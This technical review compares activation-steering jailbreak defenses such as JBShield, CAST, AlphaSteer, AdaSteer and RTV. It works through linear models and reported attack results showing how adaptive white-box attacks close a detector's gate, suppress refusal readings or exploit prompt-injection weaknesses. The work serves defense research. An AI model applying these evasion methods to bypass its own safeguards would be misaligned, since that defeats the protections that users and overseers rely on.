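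Adding the refusal direction as a second target made almost no difference. Success rose from 50.0% to 53.4% only because the combined attack produced fewer prompts, and each attack succeeded on 47 of the 100 requests. Derya and Sunar conclude that an attack on JBShield needs to suppress refusal as well as evade the detector, but their figures don't really support this, since lowering the toxic score alone produced nearly all of the effect. If the toxic vector overlaps strongly with what refusal depends on, the second target should be largely redundant.

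Lowering the toxic score often removed refusal, but suppressing refusal rarely brought the toxic score below its threshold. The linear model produces this asymmetry when the gate margin is larger than the refusal margin, as in its second example.

Recalibrating JBShield didn't remove the weakness. Derya and Sunar rebuilt the vectors and thresholds with 10 to 50 examples of each kind of prompt and repeated the combined attack each time. The attack's success rate against the detector ranged from 43.6% with 20 examples to 64.1% with 40, and it didn't fall steadily as the number of examples grew.

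### Why steering still stopped some attacks

The figures so far concern the detector alone. When Derya and Sunar ran the combined attack against the steering component, it produced 27 harmful answers (30.7%) instead of 47 (53.4%) from the same number of prompts.

This is puzzling if steering runs only on flagged prompts. The toxic score was below its threshold on all 88 prompts, so the detector flagged none of them. Steering should not have run, and the success rate should have stayed at about 53%.

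The two papers differ on when steering runs. Zhang and colleagues write that it is "activated only when a jailbreak prompt is detected", which requires both scores to be high. Derya and Sunar describe the trigger in two ways. In their account of JBShield's design, a high toxic score triggers the addition and a high jailbreak score independently triggers the subtraction. In their results, they write that steering applies to prompts "detected as jailbreaks".

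Their results fit independent triggers much better. The jailbreak score was high on every prompt, so the subtraction would have run on all 88 and the addition on none. The drop appeared in all nine runs of the combined attack, including those with recalibrated vectors, and ranged from 13 to 26 percentage points, so chance differences between answers are an unlikely cause. The original tests also showed that subtracting the jailbreak vector can protect Llama 3 8B without the toxic step. Average attack success was still only about 6%, compared with 49% for the undefended model.

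If this reading is right, the toxic half of the steering failed completely, and any remaining protection came from the jailbreak half. The 30.7% success rate would then understate how often attacks would succeed against JBShield as Zhang and colleagues describe it. With a joint trigger, an attack that keeps the trigger from firing avoids all steering, so its success rate should be close to the 53.4% measured against the detector.

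An attacker could also try to switch off the subtraction by lowering both scores. That may be difficult, because Derya and Sunar found that lowering one score tended to raise the other. Their attacks on both scores at once had success rates of 6.0% to 40.2% against the detector, compared with 50.0% for attacks on the toxic score alone. However, one low score was enough to get past the detector, so these attacks could stop before both were low.

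### Separating the two weaknesses

JBShield flags a prompt only when both scores are high. This is a separate weakness, because an attacker can evade detection by lowering either one. In every run of the combined attack, all the prompts had a jailbreak score above the threshold, so a detector that used only that score would have caught them all.

The two-score rule makes the gate easier to close, but it doesn't explain the harmful answers. The attack on the jailbreak score exploited this rule on every prompt and got no harmful answers, because the model still refused. The overlap between the toxic vector and refusal affects whether the model can still refuse once the gate has closed.

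Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of JBShield without the two-score rule. It keeps only the toxic vector, which it reads to detect harm and adds to produce a safe answer, so it is very close to the single-direction design. With this version, none of the five models gave an unsafe answer on two collections of plain harmful requests. But without any defense, only Mistral 7B had much room for improvement, with 30% unsafe answers on one collection and 10% on the other.

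The team didn't report how this version performs against jailbreaks. With the same vector and threshold, its gate would have stayed closed on all 94 prompts from the attack on the toxic score, and it has no jailbreak vector to use instead. Removing the two-score rule this way would leave the shared vector as exposed as before.

The other way to remove the two-score rule is to act when either score is high, which would cause more false alarms. Zhang and colleagues took 850 jailbreak prompts and replaced only the harmful content with harmless content. Even with the two-score rule, JBShield wrongly flagged about 81% of these prompts in Mistral 7B and Vicuna 13B, but only 7% in Llama 3 8B. If either score were enough, it would probably flag most of them in every model, because they keep the wording that raises the jailbreak score.

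### What the re-test leaves open

The re-test covered only one model and one family of attacks. The attacker could see the model's weights and activations, which most users of a commercial model can't. With 94 prompts, the 50.0% success rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the small differences between the stronger attacks are weak evidence that one works better than another. Derya and Sunar propose a replacement detector, Representation Trajectory Verification, but it changes the vector, the number of layers and the decision rule, so its results don't isolate the effect of sharing a vector.

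Neither team tested a version of JBShield that reads one vector and adds another. That comparison would not be enough if the new condition vector overlapped with refusal just as much. A better test would keep JBShield's rule and steering vectors, replace only the vector behind the toxic score with one that overlaps less with refusal, and attack both versions until their gates close. If the new version then refused far more often, the shared vector would be the likely cause of the old version's harmful answers.

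## How do other designs separate the trigger from the refusal vector?

Several published defenses use one vector to decide when to steer and another to produce the refusal. In some of these defenses, the two vectors are less separate than they look, because vectors with different names can come from the same contrast between the same examples.

The table compares six designs. AlphaSteer (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) and CAST are refusal defenses. InferAligner protects a weakly trained model with a vector from a better trained one, and SCANS aims to reduce needless refusals. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS; Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) and *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) present general steering methods, which their developers tested on tasks such as reducing toxic language. The last column assumes that a developer has adapted these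 two methods to refusal.

| Design | What it reads | What it adds | Layers and tokens | What a harmful input must change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | condition vector, from harmful and harmless prompts | refusal vector, from refusing and complying answers | gate at an early layer, once per prompt; push at later layers, throughout the answer | the similarity to the condition vector, and the model's own refusal |
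| InferAligner | harm direction of the defended model | harm direction of a safety-trained model | gate on the prompt; push at several layers | the defended model's harm reading, and whatever refusal that model has |
| SCANS | refusal vectors at some layers | refusal vectors at other layers | gate on the prompt; push at several layers | the similarity to the refusal vectors |
| DSAS | a classifier's score, from unwanted and control examples | any steering change, from unwanted and target examples | same layer, every token | the scores at the steered layers, and the model's own refusal |
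| GAPS | each entry of the activation separately | the matching entry of the steering vector, from the same examples | same layer, current token | the outer gate or enough of the entries, and the model's own refusal |
| AlphaSteer | one learned vector per layer | refusal vector, scaled by the reading | same layer, at several middle layers | a weighted sum of the learned reading and the refusal reading |

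### CAST: different data and different layers

Of the six designs, CAST most clearly separates the trigger from the refusal vector, in both data and layers. But it stopped few jailbreaks when Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared it with their own method in *AdaSteer*. They tested seven types of jailbreak, including role play, optimized prompts, ciphers and translations. The table shows average defense success, the share of jailbreak prompts that failed.

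| Model | No defense | CAST | InferAligner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.1% | 63.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.4% | 42.0% | 65.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.3% | 34.1% | 70.7% |

CAST helped substantially on Llama but hardly at all on the other two models. The Llama gain may be overstated, because the seven rates printed for the undefended model average 44.6%, not 38.1%.

Separate vectors couldn't have prevented these failures. More than half of these jailbreaks already worked on the undefended models, so there was no refusal for the separation to protect. In those cases, the defense's success depends on whether the trigger fires and whether the steering is strong enough to cause a refusal.

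The examples used to build the condition vector determine which requests open the gate. CAST originally builds this vector by contrasting plainly worded harmful requests with everyday instructions, and a request in a cipher resembles neither. CAST stopped none of the cipher prompts on any of the three models. Zhao and colleagues don't report whether the gate stayed closed or opened but the steering was too weak to cause a refusal.

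Some of the failures must have another cause. On Llama, CAST stopped 46% of the translated prompts, while the undefended model stopped 67%. On Qwen, CAST did worse than no defense on four of the seven types. The models always output the most likely next token, so a closed gate should have left their answers unchanged. Unless the runs differed otherwise, the gate opened on these prompts and steering turned refusals into failures, perhaps by damaging the text.

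Canesse and colleagues measured the gate's effect more cleanly by giving CAST the same refusal vector and strength as always-on steering, so any difference between the two should come from the gate. Replacing always-on steering with CAST lowered the refusal rate on close variants of harmful prompts from 87.1% to 58.5% on Gemma 4B, from 89.9% to 67.5% on Mistral 7B, from 95.6% to 82.5% on Qwen 3B and from 88.4% to 81.5% on Llama 8B. The variants were paraphrases, translations and misspellings, none designed to get past a gate. The training data for the condition vector included harmful prompts that each model had answered.

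CAST's results also depend heavily on how a team sets it up. Sheng and colleagues ran it on the same three models as the AdaSteer team, with a slightly different set of jailbreaks, and got defense success rates of about 81%, 67% and 73%. It stopped between 33% and 80% of the cipher prompts. But all three models scored 0% on two sets of math problems, on which they had scored 44% to 96% without steering. On Llama, most of the math problems had condition values on the side of the threshold that triggers refusal. A condition that triggers refusal on so much unrelated text will also trigger it on more jailbreaks, so the higher figures don't show that CAST had become better at recognizing harm.

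### Vectors from another model or another layer

InferAligner measures the prompt's activations along a harm direction from the defended model and, if the value is high enough, adds a direction taken from a safety-trained model. Both directions come from contrasts between harmful and harmless prompts. The two models must be closely related, such as two versions of the same base model, because a direction from one model has no particular meaning in an unrelated model's activation space. Because the models are related, the two directions are also likely to be similar.

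The similarity matters less here than in other designs, because the defended model has little refusal of its own for an attack to remove, and the gate margin provides nearly all the protection. In contrast, all three models in the AdaSteer tests already had safety training. If such a model also supplies the added vector, both vectors come from the same contrast in the same model, and the design is close to one with a shared direction.

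InferAligner had higher average defense success than CAST on all three models, but it also caused more needless refusals. On safe questions that sound dangerous, InferAligner lowered Llama's compliance from 94.4% to 80.5% and Gemma's from 86.3% to 74.5%. With CAST, Llama complied with 95.0% of these questions and Gemma with 82.0%. InferAligner stopped no cipher prompts on Llama or Qwen, which was no better than CAST.

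SCANS uses refusal vectors both to classify the prompt and to steer, but at different layers. It classifies the prompt by comparing its activations with the vectors at some layers, and steers with the vectors at others. Each layer has its own vector, but all of them come from the same contrast, so the trigger and steering vectors differ only as far as the model's processing between those layers makes them differ.

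SCANS carries a further risk because, to reduce needless refusals, it subtracts the refusal vector from prompts that it classifies as harmless. If it misclassifies a harmful prompt as harmless, it weakens the model's refusal instead of leaving it unchanged. In the linear model with a shared direction, an attack that closes the gate would then need a shift of $\max(a,\, b-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the push. With $a=3$, $b=4$ and $\alpha=8$, the attack needs a shift of 3, compared with 4 against the undefended model, so the defense makes the attack easier.

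### DSAS: a learned classifier as the gate

DSAS replaces the on-off decision with a number between 0 and 1. For a method that adds a vector $v$ with strength $\alpha$, its formula is

$$h' = h + g(h)\,\alpha v, \qquad g(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \cdot h + \beta)}}$$

Each steered layer has its own classifier, with a weight vector $\theta$ and an offset $\beta$. The program computes the classifier's score for every token and scales the steering by it. To train the classifier, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues average the activations over all tokens of each example, because it is often unclear which words make a sentence unwanted.

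The method uses up to three sets of examples. The classifier learns to separate unwanted examples from control examples, which steering should leave unchanged. The steering vector comes from unwanted examples and target examples, which show the behavior the developer wants instead. If the target behavior is narrow, such as a specific kind of refusal, the control set should be different from the target set and much broader. If the target is broad, such as safe text in general, the two sets are identical, so the classifier and the steering vector come from the same data.

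Sharing data in this way doesn't cause the coupled failure when the task is to reduce toxic language. An input that closes the gate makes roughly the change that the push would have made, as with JBShield's jailbreak vector. In refusal steering, an input that closes the gate makes a change opposite to the push, so good results on toxicity are little evidence of how well the same gate would hold up in a refusal defense.

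A developer who adapted DSAS to refusal would probably use harmful requests as the unwanted set, ordinary requests as the control set and refusals as the target. The classifier and the push would then come from different contrasts, much as in CAST, and an attacker would have to keep the scores low at several layers and on many tokens. But because the gate is gradual rather than a step, the attacker could defeat it without fully closing it, by lowering the scores until the push is too weak to restore the refusal.

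The team also describes a version that trains the gate and the steering change together. Without constraints, training pushes the gate towards 1 on every input, which amounts to always-on steering. To prevent this, the team added a penalty for changing the activations of control examples. The gate and the steering change are no longer independent in this version, because each adapts to the other during training.

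### GAPS: a gate for every dimension

GAPS keeps a gate such as CAST's or DSAS's and adds a second decision about which of the activation's entries to steer. The formula is

$$h' = h + \alpha\, g(h)\, \big(m^{\text{sep}} \odot m^{\text{post}}(h)\big) \odot v$$

where $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry and both $m$ vectors contain only zeros and ones. The first, $m^{\text{sep}}$, is fixed in advance and keeps the entries that reliably differ between unwanted and wanted examples. The second, $m^{\text{post}}$, changes with every token. It models each entry's values in the two sets as bell curves and steers the entry only if its current value is more likely under the curve for unwanted examples.

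GAPS computes both sets of gates and the steering vector from the same examples at the same layer. If an entry varies equally widely in the wanted and unwanted examples, its gate in $m^{\text{post}}$ opens exactly when its value is closer to the unwanted average than to the wanted one. The push then moves the entry along the line between those averages. The trigger and the push therefore use the same coordinate for each of thousands of entries. This makes steering more selective but does not make the trigger independent of the push.

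The selectivity helped reduce toxicity on Gemma 3 4B, where 6.52% of unsteered continuations were toxic. Under the same limits on lost fluency and knowledge, DSAS alone reduced this to 3.52%, and DSAS with GAPS to 0.48%. With CAST as the outer gate, adding GAPS lowered the rate from 3.70% to 2.14%. Fereidouni and colleagues found that most of the gain came from $m^{\text{post}}$. They didn't test jailbreaks or adaptive attacks. The outer gate also remains a single point of failure, because the program adds nothing when $g(h)$ is zero, whatever the other gates do.

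### AlphaSteer: a learned matrix

AlphaSteer has no separate gate. At each steered layer, it multiplies the activation by a learned matrix $\Delta$ and adds the result:

$$h' = h + \lambda \Delta h$$

Sheng and colleagues choose $\Delta$ with the aim of making $\Delta h$ close to the refusal vector $r$ for malicious prompts and close to zero for benign ones, so that steering has little effect on benign prompts. The vector $r$ is the difference in mean activation between harmful prompts that the model refused and harmful prompts that it answered.

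To meet the first condition, the team collects activations from about 14,000 benign prompts and selects the 60% of directions along which these activations have the smallest components. These directions approximate the null space of the benign activations. A projection matrix $P$ removes everything outside this space before the rest of the method acts. To meet the second condition, the team fits a regression on 2,000 malicious prompts, using the same target vector $r$ for every prompt.

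The null space has many dimensions, which might suggest that AlphaSteer monitors a whole subspace. But because every malicious prompt has the same target, the solution takes a much simpler form. Writing $H$ for the matrix of $N$ malicious activations, $\mu$ for their average and $\kappa$ for the penalty that keeps the regression from overfitting, the formula for $\Delta$ reduces to

$$\Delta = r\,w^\top, \qquad w = N\,\big(P H H^\top P + \kappa P\big)^{+}\mu$$

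where $^{+}$ denotes the pseudoinverse, a form of inverse for matrices that have none. It follows that

$$\Delta h = (w \cdot h)\, r$$

At each layer, AlphaSteer measures the activation along one direction, $w$, and adds another, $r$, in proportion to that measurement. Like CAST, it is a conditional defense with a condition vector ($w$) and a refusal vector ($r$), but it varies the steering strength continuously instead of switching it on or off. AlphaSteer's matrix holds far more numbers than the method needs: for Llama 3.1 8B, it has nearly 17 million entries per layer, while $w$ and $r$ together have 8,192.

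The fit partly determines the angle between the two vectors. The regression's target is a reading of 1 on all malicious prompts, whether the model refused or answered them. Since $r$ is the difference between the averages of two such groups, $w \cdot r$ should be about $1 - 1 = 0$. If the fit is good, the vector that AlphaSteer reads is almost perpendicular to the one it adds.

This protects less than it seems to, because the model's own refusal may depend on a direction other than $r$. If that direction is the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts, $w$ has a positive cosine with it, as does any gate that reads higher on harmful prompts. The cosine could still be small, since $P$ removes the directions in which benign activations vary most. Sheng and colleagues don't report the cosine.

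### What AlphaSteer's gradual push means for an attacker

AlphaSteer's formula also has no floor. If an input moves the reading below zero, the program subtracts the refusal vector. Take the linear model again, with a refusal margin of $b=4$, a push of $\alpha=8$ on the original request and a distance of $a=3$ to the point where the reading reaches zero. Suppose that $w$ is perpendicular to the direction behind the model's refusal, and that the push acts along that direction. The attacker has to lower a single weighted sum of the two readings, at a cost of

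$$\frac{b + \alpha}{\sqrt{1 + (\alpha/a)^2}} \approx 4.2$$

The cost would be 5 for a step gate with perpendicular vectors and the same margins, and 4 with no defense. In this example, strengthening the push to $\alpha = 80$ lowers the cost to about 3.1, less than for the undefended model, because a slightly negative reading is enough for the program to cancel the model's refusal. Setting negative readings to zero would restore the cost to 5 in both cases. Text that produces clearly negative readings may be hard to find, so the example is more a reason to check real systems than proof of a flaw.

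Sheng and colleagues' own tests suggest that the strength of the push can be critical. Against one published jailbreak, AlphaSteer's defense success on Llama 3.1 8B was 99% at the default strength of $\lambda = 0.5$, 49% at 0.45 and 2% at 0.4. The push is the product of $\lambda$ and the reading, so a version of this jailbreak that lowered the readings by a fifth at every steered layer would get roughly the same push as at $\lambda = 0.4$. The defense would probably fail even though the gate would still be mostly open.

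### The white-box test

On ordinary jailbreaks, AlphaSteer raised average defense success from 48% for the undefended model to about 92% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 21% to about 97% on Qwen2.5 7B, and from 25% to about 98% on Gemma 2 9B. Sheng and colleagues then ran a white-box attack on Llama, in which the attacker can see the model's internals, and gave it 200 steps to optimize its prompts.

| System | Defense success | Final loss of the attack |
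|---|---|---|
| No defense | 57.5% | 1.28 |
| Always-on steering with a fixed refusal vector | 79.5% | 1.55 |
| AlphaSteer | 95.5% | 1.78 |

A higher loss means that the attack ended further from its goal. The team states that the attack had "full access to the steering method", but doesn't describe any objective that targets the reading $w \cdot h$. If the attack calculated its steps through the steered model, it could have lowered the reading as a side effect, but it didn't have to. The team also doesn't report the readings on the final prompts, so it is unclear whether the attack failed to lower them or never moved far in that direction. In the re-test of JBShield, by contrast, the most effective attacks explicitly targeted the detector's toxic score.

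It is also odd that always-on steering did worse here than gated steering, because in the linear model it is at least as hard to beat with the same push. The fixed vector may have been weaker than AlphaSteer's push on harmful prompts. Sheng and colleagues suggest instead that AlphaSteer slows the attack by forcing it "to overcome a more complex geometry". Each layer adds only one linear reading, although the effects of many layers could combine into something complicated. If this explanation is right, it is a reason for caution, because an attack that makes slow progress in 200 steps may succeed with more steps or a better search.

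*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) protects AI agents against indirect prompt injection, in which a web page or email contains instructions that the agent mistakes for its user's. It subtracts a fixed direction from the activations of all text that the agent's tools return, so there is no trigger for an attacker to disable.

Russinovich tested CounterSteer against a gradient-based attack that was given the defense's exact vector and strength, and the attack succeeded in only 2 of 52 cases. But the same optimized text worked in only 22 of 52 cases on the undefended model, where plain injections had worked in 26. Since the optimized attack was no stronger than plain injections even without a defense, its failure against CounterSteer is weak evidence of robustness.

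CounterSteer's main weakness is injections that change the details of an otherwise legitimate action. Gradient-based attacks on this weakness did no better than unoptimized injections, which Russinovich calls "a limit of the attack construction, not a robustness certificate". But a simple search over wordings, with no access to the model's internals, succeeded on 13 of 18 samples.

AlphaSteer's test has a stronger baseline, since the attack succeeded against the undefended model 42.5% of the time, but it covers only one attack on one model. A more informative test would include an attack aimed at $w \cdot h$, report the values it reached, and try searches that don't use gradients. Russinovich also mentions a pilot in which AlphaSteer did worse than a fixed vector at preventing prompt injection, but that is a different task and the paper gives no figures.

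### What separation costs

Using separate vectors lets a designer choose each for its own task, which helps because a good detector may be useless for steering. Russinovich found a direction that cleanly separated prompt injections, but steering with it still let about 30% of attacks succeed. The designer also has to collect data for both vectors, tune both and check both for side effects.

AlphaSteer needs the most data of the refusal defenses compared here, and the benign examples matter most. When Sheng and colleagues reduced them from about 14,000 to 3,000, Llama's compliance with safe questions that sound dangerous fell from 91.2% to 58%. With only 1,000, average defense success rose to 99.7%, but the defense had become more like always-on steering because it applied the refusal vector across more of the activation space. The benign data doesn't need to include every topic, however.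 Removing all the math problems from it barely changed Llama's math scores.

Separating the trigger from the refusal vector also adds settings to choose. CAST requires a separate search to configure its gate, in addition to tuning the steering. AlphaSteer has no threshold, but its designer has to choose how much of the activation space counts as the null space. Raising that share from 10% to 99% increased defense success on Llama from 82% to 99% but lowered the average score on four usefulness tests from 67 to 42. The best steering strength also varied between models, from 0.14 for Gemma to 0.5 for Llama.

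Even with a large benign set, the push doesn't always vanish on harmless prompts. Canesse and colleagues tested AlphaSteer on the same close variants that they used for CAST:

| Model | Harmful variants refused | Benign variants answered | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 92.5% | 94.2% | −4.9 points |
| Mistral 7B | 73.2% | 95.8% | −10.3 points |
| Llama 8B | 87.7% | 73.8% | −2.5 points |
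| Gemma 4B | 65.8% | 94.8% | −10.2 points |

AlphaSteer refused more of the harmful variants than CAST on every model and also answered more of the benign ones. But it lost more than CAST on MMLU on every model, by about 10 points on Gemma and 9 on Mistral, possibly because multiple-choice questions look unlike most of the benign examples, so the reading on them isn't close to zero. On Llama 8B, most of the benign prompts that AlphaSteer refused had the same structure as a harmful prompt, and far fewer shared only its alarming words. The learned vector apparently encoded the form of the harmful requests as well as their content.

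The balance changed on Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model with 109 billion parameters. Without steering, the model refused 18.0% of the harmful variants and answered 98.6% of the benign ones. With AlphaSteer, it refused 79.7% of the harmful variants but answered only 74.8% of the benign ones. With CAST, it refused 44.6% and answered 94.6%.

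## Can a shared direction work in the defender's favor?

A shared direction can help the defender if suppressing refusal triggers the defense instead of disabling it. AdaSteer steers harder towards refusal as the reading along its refusal direction falls. Representation Trajectory Verification, a detector, flags prompts whose refusal readings look abnormal. HARC instead trains the model to raise its harm and refusal signals together. All three do well against most ordinary jailbreaks, but only Representation Trajectory Verification has been tested against attackers who knew how it worked.

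### A gate that opens on low readings

In the linear model, suppose the gate opens at readings of $\tau_g$ or less, and $\tau_g$ is at least $\tau_r$, the level below which the unsteered model complies. Any reading low enough for the unsteered model to comply then also opens the gate. The attacker can't avoid this by raising the reading above $\tau_g$, because the model refuses there even without steering. To overcome the steering as well, the attacker has to lower the reading by $b + \alpha$. With $b=4$ and $\alpha=8$ this is 12, the same as for always-on steering, compared with 4 for the gate on high readings in the first example. If $\tau_g$ is lower than $\tau_r$, the model complies and the gate stays closed at readings between the two, so the attacker only has to lower the reading by $b$.

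But the model also answers harmless requests, so their readings are below $\tau_r$ too. This gate opens on nearly all of them, which in practice makes the defense always-on steering. The defense needs another measurement to distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones whose refusal signal an attacker has suppressed.

### AdaSteer's two laws

AdaSteer takes that measurement along a second direction. Zhao and colleagues, who developed it, start from three groups of prompts: harmful requests that the model refused, harmful requests that it answered, and harmless requests that it answered. Two differences of means give the directions:

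$$d_R = \mu_{\text{refused harmful}} - \mu_{\text{answered harmful}}, \qquad d_H = \mu_{\text{answered harmless}} - \mu_{\text{answered harmful}}$$

The paper calls $d_R$ the rejection direction and $d_H$ the harmfulness direction, although $d_H$ points towards harmless requests. The groups were very small, with 15 answered harmful requests for Llama 3.1 8B, 13 for Qwen2.5 7B and 5 for Gemma 2 9B, and equal numbers in the other two groups.

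AdaSteer measures both readings from the average of the answered harmful requests:

$$x = (h - \mu_{\text{answered harmful}}) \cdot d_R, \qquad y = (h - \mu_{\text{answered harmful}}) \cdot d_H$$

The "Rejection Law" is the team's finding that inputs with lower $x$ need a stronger push before the model refuses, and that the relationship is nearly linear. The linear model predicts this too, since restoring a refusal takes a push of $\tau_r - x$. The "Harmfulness Law" is that jailbreak prompts have lower $y$ than harmless requests.

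The team fitted a line to each relationship to get two steering coefficients, then adjusted the lines on a validation set that included four role-play jailbreaks. For Llama 3.1 8B the lines are

$$\lambda_r = -0.02\,x - 1.2, \qquad \lambda_c = 0.017\,y + 0.25$$

where $\lambda_r$ sets the push towards refusal and $\lambda_c$ a push towards compliance. Both have upper and lower limits, because extreme values can garble the model's output. On Llama, $\lambda_r$ stays between 0.08 and 0.22, so it changes only while $x$ is between −64 and −71.

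The table shows averages on Llama for several kinds of prompt that the model had answered.

| Prompts | Refusal reading $x$ | Refusal coefficient $\lambda_r$ | Harmlessness reading $y$ | Compliance coefficient $\lambda_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN (fluent optimized jailbreaks) | −74.8 | 0.22 | −17.4 | 0.03 |
| Ciphers | −72.2 | 0.20 | −12.8 | 0.10 |
| GCG (optimized strings) | −26.4 | 0.08 | −17.0 | 0.01 |
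| Safe questions that sound dangerous (XSTest) | −40.7 | 0.08 | 18.4 | 0.32 |
| Everyday requests (AlpacaEval) | −51.0 | 0.09 | 6.0 | 0.22 |

The harmlessness reading cleanly separates the harmless requests from the jailbreaks, but the refusal reading alone can't, because the harmless requests fall between the jailbreaks with the lowest and highest refusal readings.

### Both pushes lie along one direction

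AdaSteer's steering formula seems to use two vectors:

$$h' = h + \lambda_r\, d_R + \lambda_c\, v_H$$

However, $v_H$ is not $d_H$. The paper's equation 9 defines it as

$$v_H = d_R\, d_R^\top d_H = (d_R \cdot d_H)\, d_R$$

The dot product $k = d_R \cdot d_H$ is a single number, so $v_H$ is a multiple of $d_R$. If $k$ is positive, $v_H$ points towards refusal, which is the opposite of what a compliance push should do. Zhao and colleagues therefore check whether adding it makes the model more compliant and reverse it if it doesn't. As long as that check works, the formula reduces to

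$$h' = h + (\lambda_r - |k|\,\lambda_c)\, d_R$$

AdaSteer steers the activation only along the refusal direction. It uses $d_H$ only to read the activation and to set the scale of the compliance push. In this report's terms, AdaSteer has a shared direction plus a second condition vector.

An attacker who wants a harmful answer now has to lower the refusal reading while raising the harmlessness reading, so that the compliance term cancels the refusal term. The difficulty depends on the angle between $d_R$ and $d_H$. Both subtract the same average, so they probably point partly the same way, in which case an input that lowers $x$ will tend to lower $y$ and look more harmful. This corresponds to a negative cosine in the earlier geometry, which makes an attack harder.

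The readings on Llama and Gemma broadly fit this pattern, but those on Qwen don't. Jailbreaks there had average harmlessness readings of 40 to 55, compared with 37 to 43 for harmless requests, so the jailbreaks looked slightly more harmless. The fitted line for $\lambda_c$ also slopes the other way on Qwen, contrary to the Harmfulness Law. The team attributes AdaSteer's good results on Qwen to tuning on the validation set.

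The design has two weaknesses. If a harmful request looks harmless along $d_H$, the defense pushes harder towards compliance and weakens the model's own refusal, as SCANS does when it misclassifies a prompt. And because $\lambda_r$ is limited, the defense stops responding once the reading is low enough. On Llama this happens at −71, and the average AutoDAN prompt is below that.

### What the ablations show

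Zhao and colleagues tested AdaSteer on the same seven types of jailbreak they used for CAST, then removed or replaced parts of AdaSteer. Each cell gives the share of jailbreak prompts stopped, then the share of safe but dangerous-sounding questions answered.

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 38.1% / 94.4% | 41.4% / 95.0% | 30.3% / 86.3% |
| AdaSteer | 91.9% / 97.9% | 91.7% / 91.1% | 85.9% / 92.8% |
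| Without the refusal push | 39.6% / 98.6% | 46.0% / 96.6% | 56.6% / 88.7% |
| Without the compliance push | 91.6% / 74.4% | 92.9% / 79.6% | 92.1% / 90.2% |
| With a reversed refusal vector as the compliance push | 92.1% / 95.2% | 87.4% / 90.6% | 91.4% / 96.6% |

AdaSteer stopped 75% to 88% of the cipher prompts, while the undefended models stopped none. It also stopped 82% to 96% of prompts that hide a request inside a coding or table-editing task. A judge rated its answers to everyday requests about as good as the original model's, preferring them 48% to 50% of the time.

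Without the compliance push, AdaSteer is almost a gate triggered only by low refusal readings. It still stopped jailbreaks, but Llama and Qwen refused many more safe questions. The judge preferred its answers only 46% of the time on Llama, 36% on Qwen and 33% on Gemma. This over-refusal is expected if harmless requests also have low readings.

By equation 9, the reversed refusal vector and $v_H$ lie on the same line, so a comparison between them can only concern their lengths and signs at each layer. The team concludes from this comparison that inverting the refusal vector is worse than using $v_H$. On Gemma, however, the reversed vector did better on both measures in the table, although answer quality fell slightly.

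On Gemma, the compliance term can also produce refusals itself. The term's average coefficient was negative on every type of jailbreak, so on average it pushed away from compliance. This explains how the version without a refusal push could still stop 56.6% of the jailbreaks.

The refusal coefficient can change sign too. On Gemma it becomes negative when $x$ exceeds 35, so AdaSteer subtracts the refusal vector from inputs that already lean towards refusal. This may explain why Gemma stopped 90% of GCG prompts with no defense but only 60% when AdaSteer ran without its compliance term. The full version of AdaSteer stopped 86%.

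Canesse and colleagues provide an independent check on the close variants that they also used for CAST and AlphaSteer:

| Model | Harmful variants refused | Benign variants answered | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 87.9% | 84.4% | −2.5 points |
| Mistral 7B | 77.2% | 96.0% | −11.9 points |
| Llama 8B | 88.5% | 65.3% | −5.8 points |
| Gemma 4B | 87.6% | 86.7% | −4.0 points |

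AdaSteer refused more harmful variants than CAST on all four models and answered more benign ones on all but Llama 8B. The Llama result is far below the 97.9% in the original tests. Many of the benign prompts AdaSteer refused on Llama reused alarming words from a harmful request, so the harmlessness reading may partly track vocabulary.

AdaSteer's results are good evidence that known jailbreaks leave a usable trace along $d_H$. But Zhao and colleagues didn't test an attack aimed at the method's two readings, so the results don't show how easily an informed attacker could remove that trace.

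### Flagging abnormal readings

Representation Trajectory Verification, or RTV, is the detector that Derya and Sunar proposed after breaking JBShield. Instead of asking whether the refusal reading is high or low, it asks whether a set of such readings looks like those of ordinary prompts. *Revisiting JBShield* builds the set from three layers of Llama 3 8B (18, 25 and 32) and the last five tokens of the prompt:

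$$F_{l,p} = \cos\big(r_l,\; h_l^{(p)}\big)$$

Here $r_l$ is the refusal direction at layer $l$ and $h_l^{(p)}$ the activation at token $p$. The result is a list $f$ of 15 numbers. RTV compares it with two reference groups, 100 harmless and 100 plainly harmful prompts, using the Mahalanobis distance:

$$d(f) = \sqrt{(f - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f - \mu)}$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the average and covariance of a group. This distance measures how unusual a list of readings is for the group, taking into account how widely each reading varies and which ones normally rise and fall together. RTV takes the smaller of the two distances and flags the prompt if it exceeds a threshold, set so that about 5% of ordinary prompts are above it.

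A plainly harmful request therefore counts as normal, and RTV relies on the model to refuse it. RTV is also only a detector, so a steering defense would have to use it as the trigger and add its own refusal vector.

The prompts that had bypassed JBShield fell between the harmless and harmful prompts. At layer 18, where the attack had acted, their refusal readings were close to zero, while those of harmless and harmful prompts lay on opposite sides of zero. By layer 32, the model's processing had moved the readings back towards the harmful side. RTV flagged all 164 of these prompts at a false positive rate of 5%, and 133 (81%) at 1%.

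The 5% is an average over harmless and harmful prompts. In one test at that setting, RTV flagged 7% of the harmless prompts, which were everyday instructions. Used as a gate, it would push about one in 14 such requests towards refusal.

### RTV against an informed attacker

Those 164 prompts came from attacks on JBShield, so they are weak evidence about attackers who know about RTV. Derya and Sunar also ran two attacks with full knowledge of RTV's directions, reference groups and threshold. The stronger one got past the detector and drew a harmful answer on 7% of requests, compared with 53.4% for the best attack on JBShield, and took 13 times as many steps on average. Most runs used nearly all of a fixed budget, so the 7% could rise with a larger one. But the successful runs finished early, which suggests that some requests are much easier to disguise than others.

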